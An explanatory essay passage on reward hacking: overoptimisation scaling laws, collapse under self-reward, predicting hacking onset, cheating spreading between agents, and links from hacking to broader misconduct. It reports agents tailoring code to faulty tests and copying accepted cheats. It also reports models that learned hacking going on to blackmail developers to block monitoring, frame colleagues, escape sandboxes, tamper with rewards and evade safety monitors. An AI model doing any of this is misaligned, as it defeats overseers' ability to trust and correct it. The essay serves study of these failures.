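An unhackable score, one that can't rise while the true reward falls, might avoid all this, but that property is fragile. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the householder. If the robot earns points for the attic and the bedroom only, the score is unhackable, because any plan that earns more points cleans at least as many rooms. If it earns points for the attic alone, it can raise its score by switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic, which leaves the house dirtier.

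Even the safe version fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns no points and is worth 1 a day. Cleaning the attic on half of all days earns half a point a day and is worth only 0.5. Switching from the first plan to the second raises the score but lowers the true value. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose among all policies that mix actions by probability, a score is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. A language model samples its words, so the summariser's owners shouldn't expect to find an unhackable grade.

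Finite sets of policies are an exception. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of that theorem. For any true reward and any finite set of policies, some informative unhackable score exists that does not just copy the true ranking, provided that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. (Visit counts record how often a policy takes each action in each state.) An engineer choosing among twenty frozen versions of the summariser is working with a finite set. But the theorem establishes only that such a score exists, and checking whether a given score qualifies requires knowing how the true reward ranks the twenty versions.

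Unhackability is also a strict standard. A score fails it by ranking even one pair of policies the wrong way round, even if no training run would move from one to the other. Only measurement can show how far real training can go before the goal suffers.

### Where the peak falls

The classic measurements are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its score as the "gold" reward. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies while tracking the gold reward.

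They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward followed

- *d*(*a* − *b d*) for best-of-*n*
- *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. The first formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

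In an invented case with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the best-of-*n* gain is *d* − 0.25*d*². It peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* (with natural logarithms), so 4 nats corresponds to *n* ≈ 147. At *d* = 4, or 16 nats, the gain is back to zero. Reaching that point would take about 24 million candidates per article, so owners who use best-of-*n* will usually run out of money before they lose the whole gain.

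The peak's position depends heavily on *b*. If *b* were 0.28 instead of 0.25, the best-of-*n* peak would move from 147 candidates to about 65. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), and the same change would move it from about 400 nats to about 170. The early part of a run, before the curve has visibly bent, gives little information about *b*, so a curve fitted to it can easily misplace the peak.

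The two peaks also show why KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same amount of optimisation and overoptimisation. Some changes to a model's behaviour increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can affect the rewards a great deal. A limit of four nats is therefore sensible only for the method on which the owners measured it.

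Gao and colleagues trace *a* and *b* to different kinds of error. Independent normal noise in the proxy makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy's score, but never makes it fall. If the correlation between them is 0.9, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.81 (0.9²) of a point of gold reward. They attribute the fall in gold reward mostly to optimisation pushing answers outside the range on which the proxy was accurate, as with the summariser's ever longer summaries. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, presumably because they were more accurate on unfamiliar answers.

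Two of their other results concern how owners might postpone the peak. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so using a bigger summariser did not make the peak come sooner. Adding a penalty for KL divergence to the reward worked much like stopping early and gave no better gold reward at any given divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

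The experiments are four years old and used GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues did not expect those models to be able to manipulate a grader deliberately, and they warned that the formulas might break down for models that could. Their gold reward was itself a model, so the curves don't measure any gap between that model and what people want. The formulas also hold only for a fixed proxy, not for a training run in which the reward changes along with the model.

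### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, supply one. In their model, the gain over the starting policy is at most

*σ* √(2 min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

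Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers, *K* is the limit on KL divergence in nats, *M* is the number of comparisons the proxy is based on, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits, both of which assume that rewards are normally distributed. The first depends on the divergence. A policy chosen without information about rewards gains nothing on average, and a policy within *K* nats of it can gain at most *σ*√(2*K*). The second depends on the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2*pM*, which is at most about *σ*√(2 log(2*pM*)) above the mean.

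Suppose the summariser's owners have 30,000 comparisons and *p* is 0.01. The data ceiling is then *σ*√(2 log 601), or about 3.58*σ*. If they buy another 270,000 comparisons, they will have ten times as much data, but the ceiling will rise by only 17 percent, to about 4.17*σ*.

The same formula suggests that the budget *K* should grow like log(*pM*), because a smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused and a larger one lets the policy exploit the proxy's errors. The ceilings meet at 6.4 nats with 30,000 comparisons and at 8.7 nats with 300,000. For best-of-*n*, these correspond to about 1,600 and 16,000 candidates, so ten times the data justifies sampling about ten times as many. For reinforcement learning, where divergence means something different in practice, the owners would still have to calibrate the budget on their own runs.

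Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the gold reward of best-of-*n* on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates each, and recorded the highest gain for each proxy.

For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak gain, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve in √*M* and 57.1 percent for a straight line in *M*. With noisy preferences, where about a third of the labels were flipped, the √(log *M*) curve fit slightly less well but still explained at least 94.7 percent of the variation in the settings reported in full.

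The steeply diminishing returns are therefore well supported. The square root is less certain, because plain log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0 percent) and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, tests on the noise-free data favoured the square root. The rule for setting *K* also has less direct support than the effect of *M*, since Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold reward, which ordinary owners don't have.

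The theory assumes that each answer's reward is independent of the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. This looks wrong for real graders, because a trained reward model generalises to answers outside its training data. The experiment relied on this generalisation when it used new prompts. The 3.58*σ* in the example is therefore better read as a guide to how gains grow with data than as a hard limit, particularly as nobody knows *p* for a real task. At *p* = 0.001, the same 30,000 comparisons would give a ceiling of 2.87*σ*.

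### Scores that never turn, and scores that turn twice

Optimising a wrong score does not always make outputs worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a score that equals the true reward plus a constant. If a grader adds 0.2 to every summary's score, the ranking is still correct. Best-of-*n* therefore picks the same summary as it would with a perfect grader, and adding candidates does no systematic harm. An error can mislead a loop that selects by rank only if it changes which outputs win.

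Wahi also shows that distance from the starting behaviour does not determine how vulnerable a system is. A loop can safely move far in a direction where the grader is accurate, or reach an exploit after hardly moving. In one production system Wahi describes, a rewritten prompt that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

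For best-of-*n* and similar methods, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four shapes that the true reward can take as selection gets stronger:

- It rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, the familiar pattern of overoptimisation.
- It falls and then rises, which they call "reward grokking".
- It falls from the start, in which case the best choice is not to select at all.

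In their account, the shape depends on how true quality changes with the proxy's score at the two ends of the range. Overoptimisation occurs when true quality rises with the score near the bottom but falls near the top. This would happen, for example, with a grader that scores prose above nonsense but padded summaries above good ones.

Khalaf and colleagues state that for any bounded true reward the curve has at most one turning point. This also seems to require that true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose summaries are ranked by proxy score, and the bottom half are bad, those from the 50th to the 95th percentile are good, those from the 95th to the 99.9th are padded and bad, and the top 0.1 percent are good. A random summary is good 45 percent of the time. The highest-scoring of 4 is good 76 percent of the time, the highest-scoring of 100 only 10 percent,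 and the highest-scoring of 5,000 over 99 percent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations with log-normal errors, though they caution that the calculations may be unreliable. Owners who see quality drop between two settings of *n* may therefore see it rise again at a larger *n*.

When there is a single peak, HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, can find it without trying each setting. It needs a set of outputs from the original model, each with a proxy score and a true score. For best-of-*n*, it converts each proxy score to a percentile *u* between 0 and 1 and weights that output by *n u*^(*n*−1), which is how likely best-of-*n* is to return something at that percentile. The weighted average of the true scores estimates the quality of best-of-*n*, and HedgeTune solves for the *n* at which this average stops rising.

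The summariser's owners could do this with 1,000 old summaries and a reference measure such as readers' answers to factual questions. The estimate becomes less reliable as *n* grows. At *n* = 147, the seven highest-graded summaries carry about 63 percent of the weight, so a few chance mistakes by readers could change the result a lot. It would be better for readers to spend most of their time on the highest-graded summaries.

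Khalaf and colleagues also tested a gentler form of selection, soft best-of-*n*, which draws one of the *n* candidates at random but favours high scores. In one experiment, the proxy matched the true reward exactly except on the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses, where the two moved in opposite directions. From about 50 candidates upwards, the best-tuned soft selection earned around 10 percent more true reward than always taking the highest score. Even a grader that is right 95 percent of the time can therefore do noticeable harm at modest values of *n*, because selection favours the responses the grader misjudges.

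### Stopping before the turn

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall with geometry, without relying on noise. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, like a cut gem. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far along that direction its point lies.

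The possible policies can be pictured as points in a solid with flat faces, where each reward increases in a fixed direction. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can't go straight on, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That new direction may lower the true reward. Each further face bends the path more, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall the longer training continues.

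Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens by running 30,400 trials in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They made the proxies by blending the true reward with a random one. The true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of trials. That share depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate for language models, but it shows that a decline can be common without being inevitable.

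The geometry leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the owners know that the true reward lies within an angle *θ* of the proxy. They should stop as soon as

(rise in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin *θ* × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

where the distance is in the space of frequencies. Take *θ* = 30 degrees and a proxy of length 1, so that the threshold is 0.5. If the policy slides along a face at 50 degrees to the proxy, the proxy rises by cos 50°, or 0.64, per unit of distance. The true reward can be at most 80 degrees from the path, so it is still rising and training can go on. If the next face turns the path to 70 degrees, the proxy rises by only 0.34 per unit. The true reward could now be 100 degrees from the path, which would mean that it was falling, so the owners stop.

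In the trials, the rule prevented every decline. But it stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, so it often stops while the true reward is still rising. On average, stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world.

The rule also requires the owners to know *θ*. If they guess too high, they stop too early and lose some reward, while too low a guess removes the guarantee, and the decline can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the way the proxy was learned, or from a costly measure of the true reward such as expert judgement. The distance is also hard to measure. For a summariser, every unfinished text is a separate state, so the owners would have to estimate the frequencies from samples, which Karwowski and colleagues say may be resource-intensive and noisy.

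Owners can track how much each further stretch of training raises the score. Under this account, a score that rises slowly while the model's behaviour keeps changing is a reason to stop and check. Whether to stop for good depends on how much harm going too far would do. If owners can restore last week's summariser in a few minutes, giving up 10 to 44 percent of the reward to rule out any decline is probably not worthwhile. It looks more worthwhile for a system whose mistakes nobody can undo.

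## How score-maximising loops get worse over time

Suppose one summary in a thousand ends with a line praising the article, and the grader overrates such lines. If the owners generate 16 summaries per article and keep the one with the highest grade, about 1.6 percent of articles will have a flattering summary among their candidates. The figure will be the same next month, because best-of-*n* selection doesn't change the program that writes the candidates. In a training loop, each round changes the program by rewarding some of what it wrote, and the next round samples from the changed program. Flattering lines can therefore become more common over time, as edits to the grade file did in the earlier example.

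Gao and colleagues' curves describe loops with a fixed grader. In other loops, the model being trained also provides the reward, so the scoring changes along with the model's behaviour. The decline in these loops is easier to follow because a short formula describes each round.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Suppose developers want to train a model on mathematics problems but have no answer key. They can sample 32 answers to each problem, find the most common one, and give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. This is sensible if the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls such rewards intrinsic because they come only from the model's own outputs or probabilities.

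In round *k*, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − *β* KL(π‖πₖ)

where πₖ is the current policy and *β* sets the price of moving away from it. At the maximum, no small shift of probability between answers brings an improvement, which requires ln[π(*y*)/πₖ(*y*)] to equal *r*(*y*)/*β* plus a constant. Hence

π(*y*) = πₖ(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward *r* is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for every other, so a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/*β*). The formula contains nothing about whether that answer is correct.

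Take *β* = 1 and a problem on which the model gives one wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right answer 30 percent of the time.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Meanwhile the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93. On a problem where the right answer starts at 0.40, the same calculation also raises it to 0.93, but in that case the increase is a real improvement.

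Real training moves more slowly because each round takes one small step towards the full update. He et al. prove that the majority answer's share still goes to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every step raises its share. Their convergence rate applies only to full updates, where the other answers' share eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/*β*) per round. With partial steps, a share that rises every round could in principle level off below 1.

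The growth compounds because each round starts from the current policy. If the penalty always measured the distance from the original model, a full update would raise the wrong answer's probability to 0.64, and further rounds would leave it there. But such a penalty can be too weak to matter. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses a KL penalty with a weight of *β* = 0.001, at which the formula multiplies the odds by e^1000.

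### Early parity, then collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 competition problems, once with the majority reward and once with the real answers. For a while, the majority run matched or beat the other on three sets of unseen problems. Then its accuracy on those problems fell while its reward kept rising. They tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every setting ended in decline. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

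Nobody had planted a loophole in these experiments. The reward itself was the weak point, and the researchers were trying to make it work.

To see how training affects a single problem, He and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time, for 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only raised the model's confidence in the answer it already favoured. Two of the other three answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This may explain much of the early improvement, since a model that solves a problem 60 percent of the time comes to solve it nearly always. Once no such problems remain, there is little left to gain.

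Sharpening can also help on problems outside the training set. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the most highly rewarded sample was mostly wrong, trained on each separately, and found that two unseen problems went from wrong to right. However, those two are a favourable choice because they had also gone from wrong to right in the single-problem runs.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same large problem set with a majority reward. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about double the starting level, and then fell steeply. By then the model was answering nearly every question with an almost random string of text followed by the same final answer.

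The update formula doesn't predict this, because it treats each problem separately and assumes that the original majority answer stays in front. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, and it can earn a perfect majority reward by giving the same answer everywhere, without doing any mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues observed that the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped just as accuracy fell. A validator can watch for both jumps without an answer key.

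### Shorter, or more repetitive

Other intrinsic rewards measure confidence directly. Several use entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next word and high when the probability is spread over many. In He and colleagues' experiments, how a loop decayed depended on the easiest way to raise its reward.

| What the reward measures | A cheap way to raise it | What happened |
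|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Give one answer every time | Slow decline |
| How far each next-word choice is from an even spread | Choose every word more decisively | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole text | Write less | Ever shorter answers |
| Low average entropy, or high average log-probability, per word | Repeat predictable words | Padding with repeated text |

Multiplying word probabilities favours short answers. If the model gives every word a probability of 0.9, a text of ten words has a probability of 0.35 and a text of a hundred words has a probability of 0.00003. He et al. expected that averaging over the words instead of multiplying would reduce this bias.

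Results from Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, cast doubt on this. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems, using four confidence rewards that all average over the words. Its answers still shrank, from about 7,300 tokens (word fragments) at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. In a comparison run that used real test cases, answers stayed at about 5,300 tokens. One of the four rewards, average log-probability, had produced repetition in He and colleagues' mathematics runs. How the loop fails therefore depends on the model and the task as well as the reward's formula.

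The early gains appeared here as well. On a standard set of coding problems, the model trained with the entropy reward reached 16.6 percent accuracy at step 30, while the model trained on real test cases reached 15.4 percent at step 100. Accuracy under the worst of the confidence rewards had fallen to 9.3 percent by step 200. Jin and colleagues found that training on confidence had made the model more confident in right and wrong programs alike, so confidence, which had produced the early gains, now distinguished them less well.

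Whether developers can repair such a model depends on when they step in. Jin and colleagues took copies of the model at several points in the run with the worst decline and continued training them on real test cases. The copy from step 50 recovered to 15.1 percent, but the copy from step 105 reached only 12.0 percent. The delay made much less difference for the entropy reward, where the early copy reached 15.1 percent and the late one 14.8 percent.

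### Where self-reward is safe enough

He and colleagues varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384 and kept every run at 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. They repeated the runs at the three smallest sizes with three random seeds and got the same result. In one extreme test, they chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model converged on the wrong answers, but its accuracy on unseen competition problems improved.

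The likely explanation is that a model can memorise an answer to each of 32 problems without changing much else. The KL divergence supports this, since it reached only 0.057 nats after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. Shafayat and colleagues add that once every sample agrees, all samples earn the same reward, so training has nothing left to reinforce. With a large supply of fresh problems, the model never reaches that point, and a template answer becomes the easier solution.

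This supports limited use, in which developers adapt a model to a small, fixed set of problems and then stop. The safe size probably varies with the reward and the task. Jin and colleagues trained on 279 coding problems, which falls between He and colleagues' stable and unstable sizes, and still saw a decline, though a slower one. With one reward, the model's accuracy on the training problems fell from 16 to 10 percent.

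For larger sets, Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They held back 1 percent of the problems, about 170, with real answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on every other test set.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training became much more stable and did about as well. A template answer earns little under this scheme, because the labels still differ from problem to problem.
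- They kept only the easiest third of the problems. The model then went through the data three times without collapsing.

The developers can use the last two remedies without an answer key, because they can judge difficulty by how often the model's answers agree. But they need the correct answers to confirm that either remedy is working.

He and colleagues also used the collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with real answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under the majority reward gained more from ordinary training, and this test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training. They say the test needs no answer key, but it tracks the accuracy of the reward, which they define by comparison with the true reward.

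### When gaming takes over

A loop with real test cases can also get worse if the tests have a loophole. Developers would like to know in advance how long they can train before gaming becomes widespread. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of gaming as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks.

The researchers recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, using versions of the open model Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They built one of two loopholes into each run. In the wireheading loophole, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the program but didn't show it, so the model could write its own, more lenient version. In the metric-gaming loophole, the model could earn full marks by hard-coding the answers to a few visible examples.

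Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacks more often before training does not necessarily reach onset sooner. The same starting model reached onset at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. More attempts could make onset earlier, presumably because a rare hack has to occur before training can reinforce it. Onset also varied between runs with identical settings.

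Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the model's billions of parameters. For each problem it keeps three probabilities, for a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws a batch of attempts from those probabilities and then updates them:

new state ∝ *α* × old state + *β*

Here *α* strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on a problem, and *β* (unrelated to the penalty weight above) adds tendencies that spill over from other problems. Both depend on which attempts the batch contained. The simulator learns these effects from a few real runs and can then play out a training plan that nobody has tried. (The working version applies the update to log-odds, so that the results remain valid probabilities.)

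Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the median onset for the larger model under eight training plans. The predictions were off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent for estimates from five real runs of the same plan. The five-run estimates were less accurate because onset varies so much between runs that five is a small sample. For one of the eight plans, both methods had zero error, probably because its runs never reached onset before training ended. Over the other seven, SimHack's average error was 12.9 percent.

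The researchers then used the simulator to choose four promising ways of ordering the problems and tested them in real training. Hacking began 96.6 percent later on average than under four ordinary orders, and accuracy without hacking, measured before hacking began, was slightly higher. The ten reference runs took about as much computing time as three runs of the larger model, so the method quickly saves computation if developers have many plans to compare.

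The common practice of putting easy problems first led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Shafayat and colleagues did succeed with easy problems, but they had removed the hard ones, whereas an easy-first order leaves them for the end. Hacks spread fastest where honest work rarely scores well. In the earlier grade-file example, if honest work scored 0.10 instead of 0.70, the odds of an edit would grow by a factor of 10 per round instead of 1.43.

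Delaying the onset of the hack doesn't prevent it, since the loophole remains. SimHack also needs reference runs in which the hack occurs and a detector that recognises it, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a problem the company noticed in February 2026 while training its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added disclaimer after disclaimer to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy that predated the habit. The behaviour arose without anyone setting up an experiment, but this is a single case from a company's own account, which gives no figures for how common the behaviour had become.

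### Gaming that spreads between agents

A group of agents can form a loop even if no one is training them. If each agent reads what the others submitted and which submissions passed, one round's output shapes the next round's behaviour.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong value. Every correct program therefore failed, and an agent could pass only by breaking an explicit rule against tailoring code to the tests. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail or report the faulty test.

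Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This difference probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because cheats appear in the record more often on problems where cheating is easy. In a cleaner experiment that assigned the records, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent.

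Thirty of 68 lone agents (44 percent) cheated even though their record was empty and they had seen no accepted cheat. Their instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and Vaid traced much of the initial cheating in teams to that sentence. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the rate of copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents evidently treat acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them code that passes the test, which no honest submission could do. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record had not labelled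 the cheat, compared with 82 percent when the record had already marked it as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, while the others did so 2 percent of the time. All of this cheating occurred on one programming problem. About a third of the agents worked on a different one, and none of them cheated.

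The effect also varied by model. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may not do the same. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to elicit hacking in agents based on small open models, and those agents then led agents based on stronger commercial models to hack too. When the system assigned tasks, it also gave hacking agents a larger share of the work.

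The weights in Vaid's experiments never changed, so the habit of cheating lasted only as long as the context. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Nobody yet knows how long the effect would last if accepted cheats entered a permanent memory or a training set.

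Both studies used set-ups built to elicit gaming, one with impossible tests and the other with deliberately induced hackers. Evidence from the field is thinner. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood Research quotes one agent that recognised the exploit as out of bounds but continued, citing an impossible task and "peers doing it". Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* agrees that bad behaviour seems to have spread through the group, but says the agents probably found the shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Redwood Research thinks some found it by accident. If the Foundation is right, the messages mainly helped agents justify cheating they were already considering, and the spread was weaker than it looks.

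### From gaming to other misconduct

Gaming a metric can do more than make the score misleading. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage safety research. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers had given the model hints about how to cheat but had never trained it to deceive.

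Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that hinted at exploits such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then looked for misconduct in unrelated settings. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for a violation to expand its own role.

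Misconduct rose as models learned to hack during training, but it did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. The researchers also trained models on a version of the tasks without the loopholes, and those models scored lower for misconduct. This suggests that the hacking was responsible, rather than just the extra training on code.

One explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, so learning to cheat also strengthens other bad traits. This fits the finding that misconduct stays low if the training prompt describes hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny tried to break the association in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. Afterwards the model's statements about hacking were more favourable, even under challenge. Yet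 when it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misconduct scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's statements about cheating may therefore be a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

In Anthropic's follow-up of August 2026, the experiment mentioned earlier, Qi and colleagues trained a much more capable model on 80 environments from the company's own training programme. Models had already hacked these environments, or reviewers had found them hackable. Anthropic reports that in simulations the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems, tampered with its reward function and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

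That model misbehaved mainly when a score was at stake, so its misconduct was narrower than in the 2025 study. The Decoder reports that even in the 2025 study, further training on human feedback produced a model that seemed aligned in conversation but remained misaligned in programming. In either case, an owner who tests a trained agent only by chatting with it could miss the problem.

All three experiments used hints, broken tests or a selection of the worst environments to make hacking far more common than developers would knowingly allow. They show what widespread hacking can do to a model, but not how much hacking an ordinary training run can contain before the same thing happens, and ordinary runs do contain some. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for faults ranging from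 reward hacking to broken tasks. It suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents it disclosed that July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, but it does not think the faults were the only cause.

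## How engagement and approval scores come apart from what people value

Suppose the owners put the summariser into a news app and stop paying raters, because readers now supply scores for free. The app records which summaries people open, how long they read and whether they tap thumbs up. These scores are reasonable to begin with, because people choose partly by what serves them, and readers who find the summaries useless will open fewer of them. Economists use the term revealed preference for the assumption that what people do shows what they want. This assumption can fail because people often do things they would rather not do, and because a system that adapts to its users also changes them.

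### Potato chips, salad and session length

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host takes the bowl away. Refilling an empty bowl is probably right if it held salad, but may be wrong if it held chips.

Their model gives each user two sets of preferences. The considered self wants to read for a while and then stop. The impulsive self reacts to each item, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without deciding whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered preferences as the user's real ones. They also assume that the platform's owners want users to be happy, so the failures in the model don't come from greed. The model needs four numbers:

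- *v* is the average value of an item while the considered self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could do elsewhere in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which they call moreishness.

The user wants to be there for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the user has had enough but stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes *W*. Hence

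welfare per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

A user whose welfare would be negative doesn't visit at all. For example, take *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5.

| Version of the app | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
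| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

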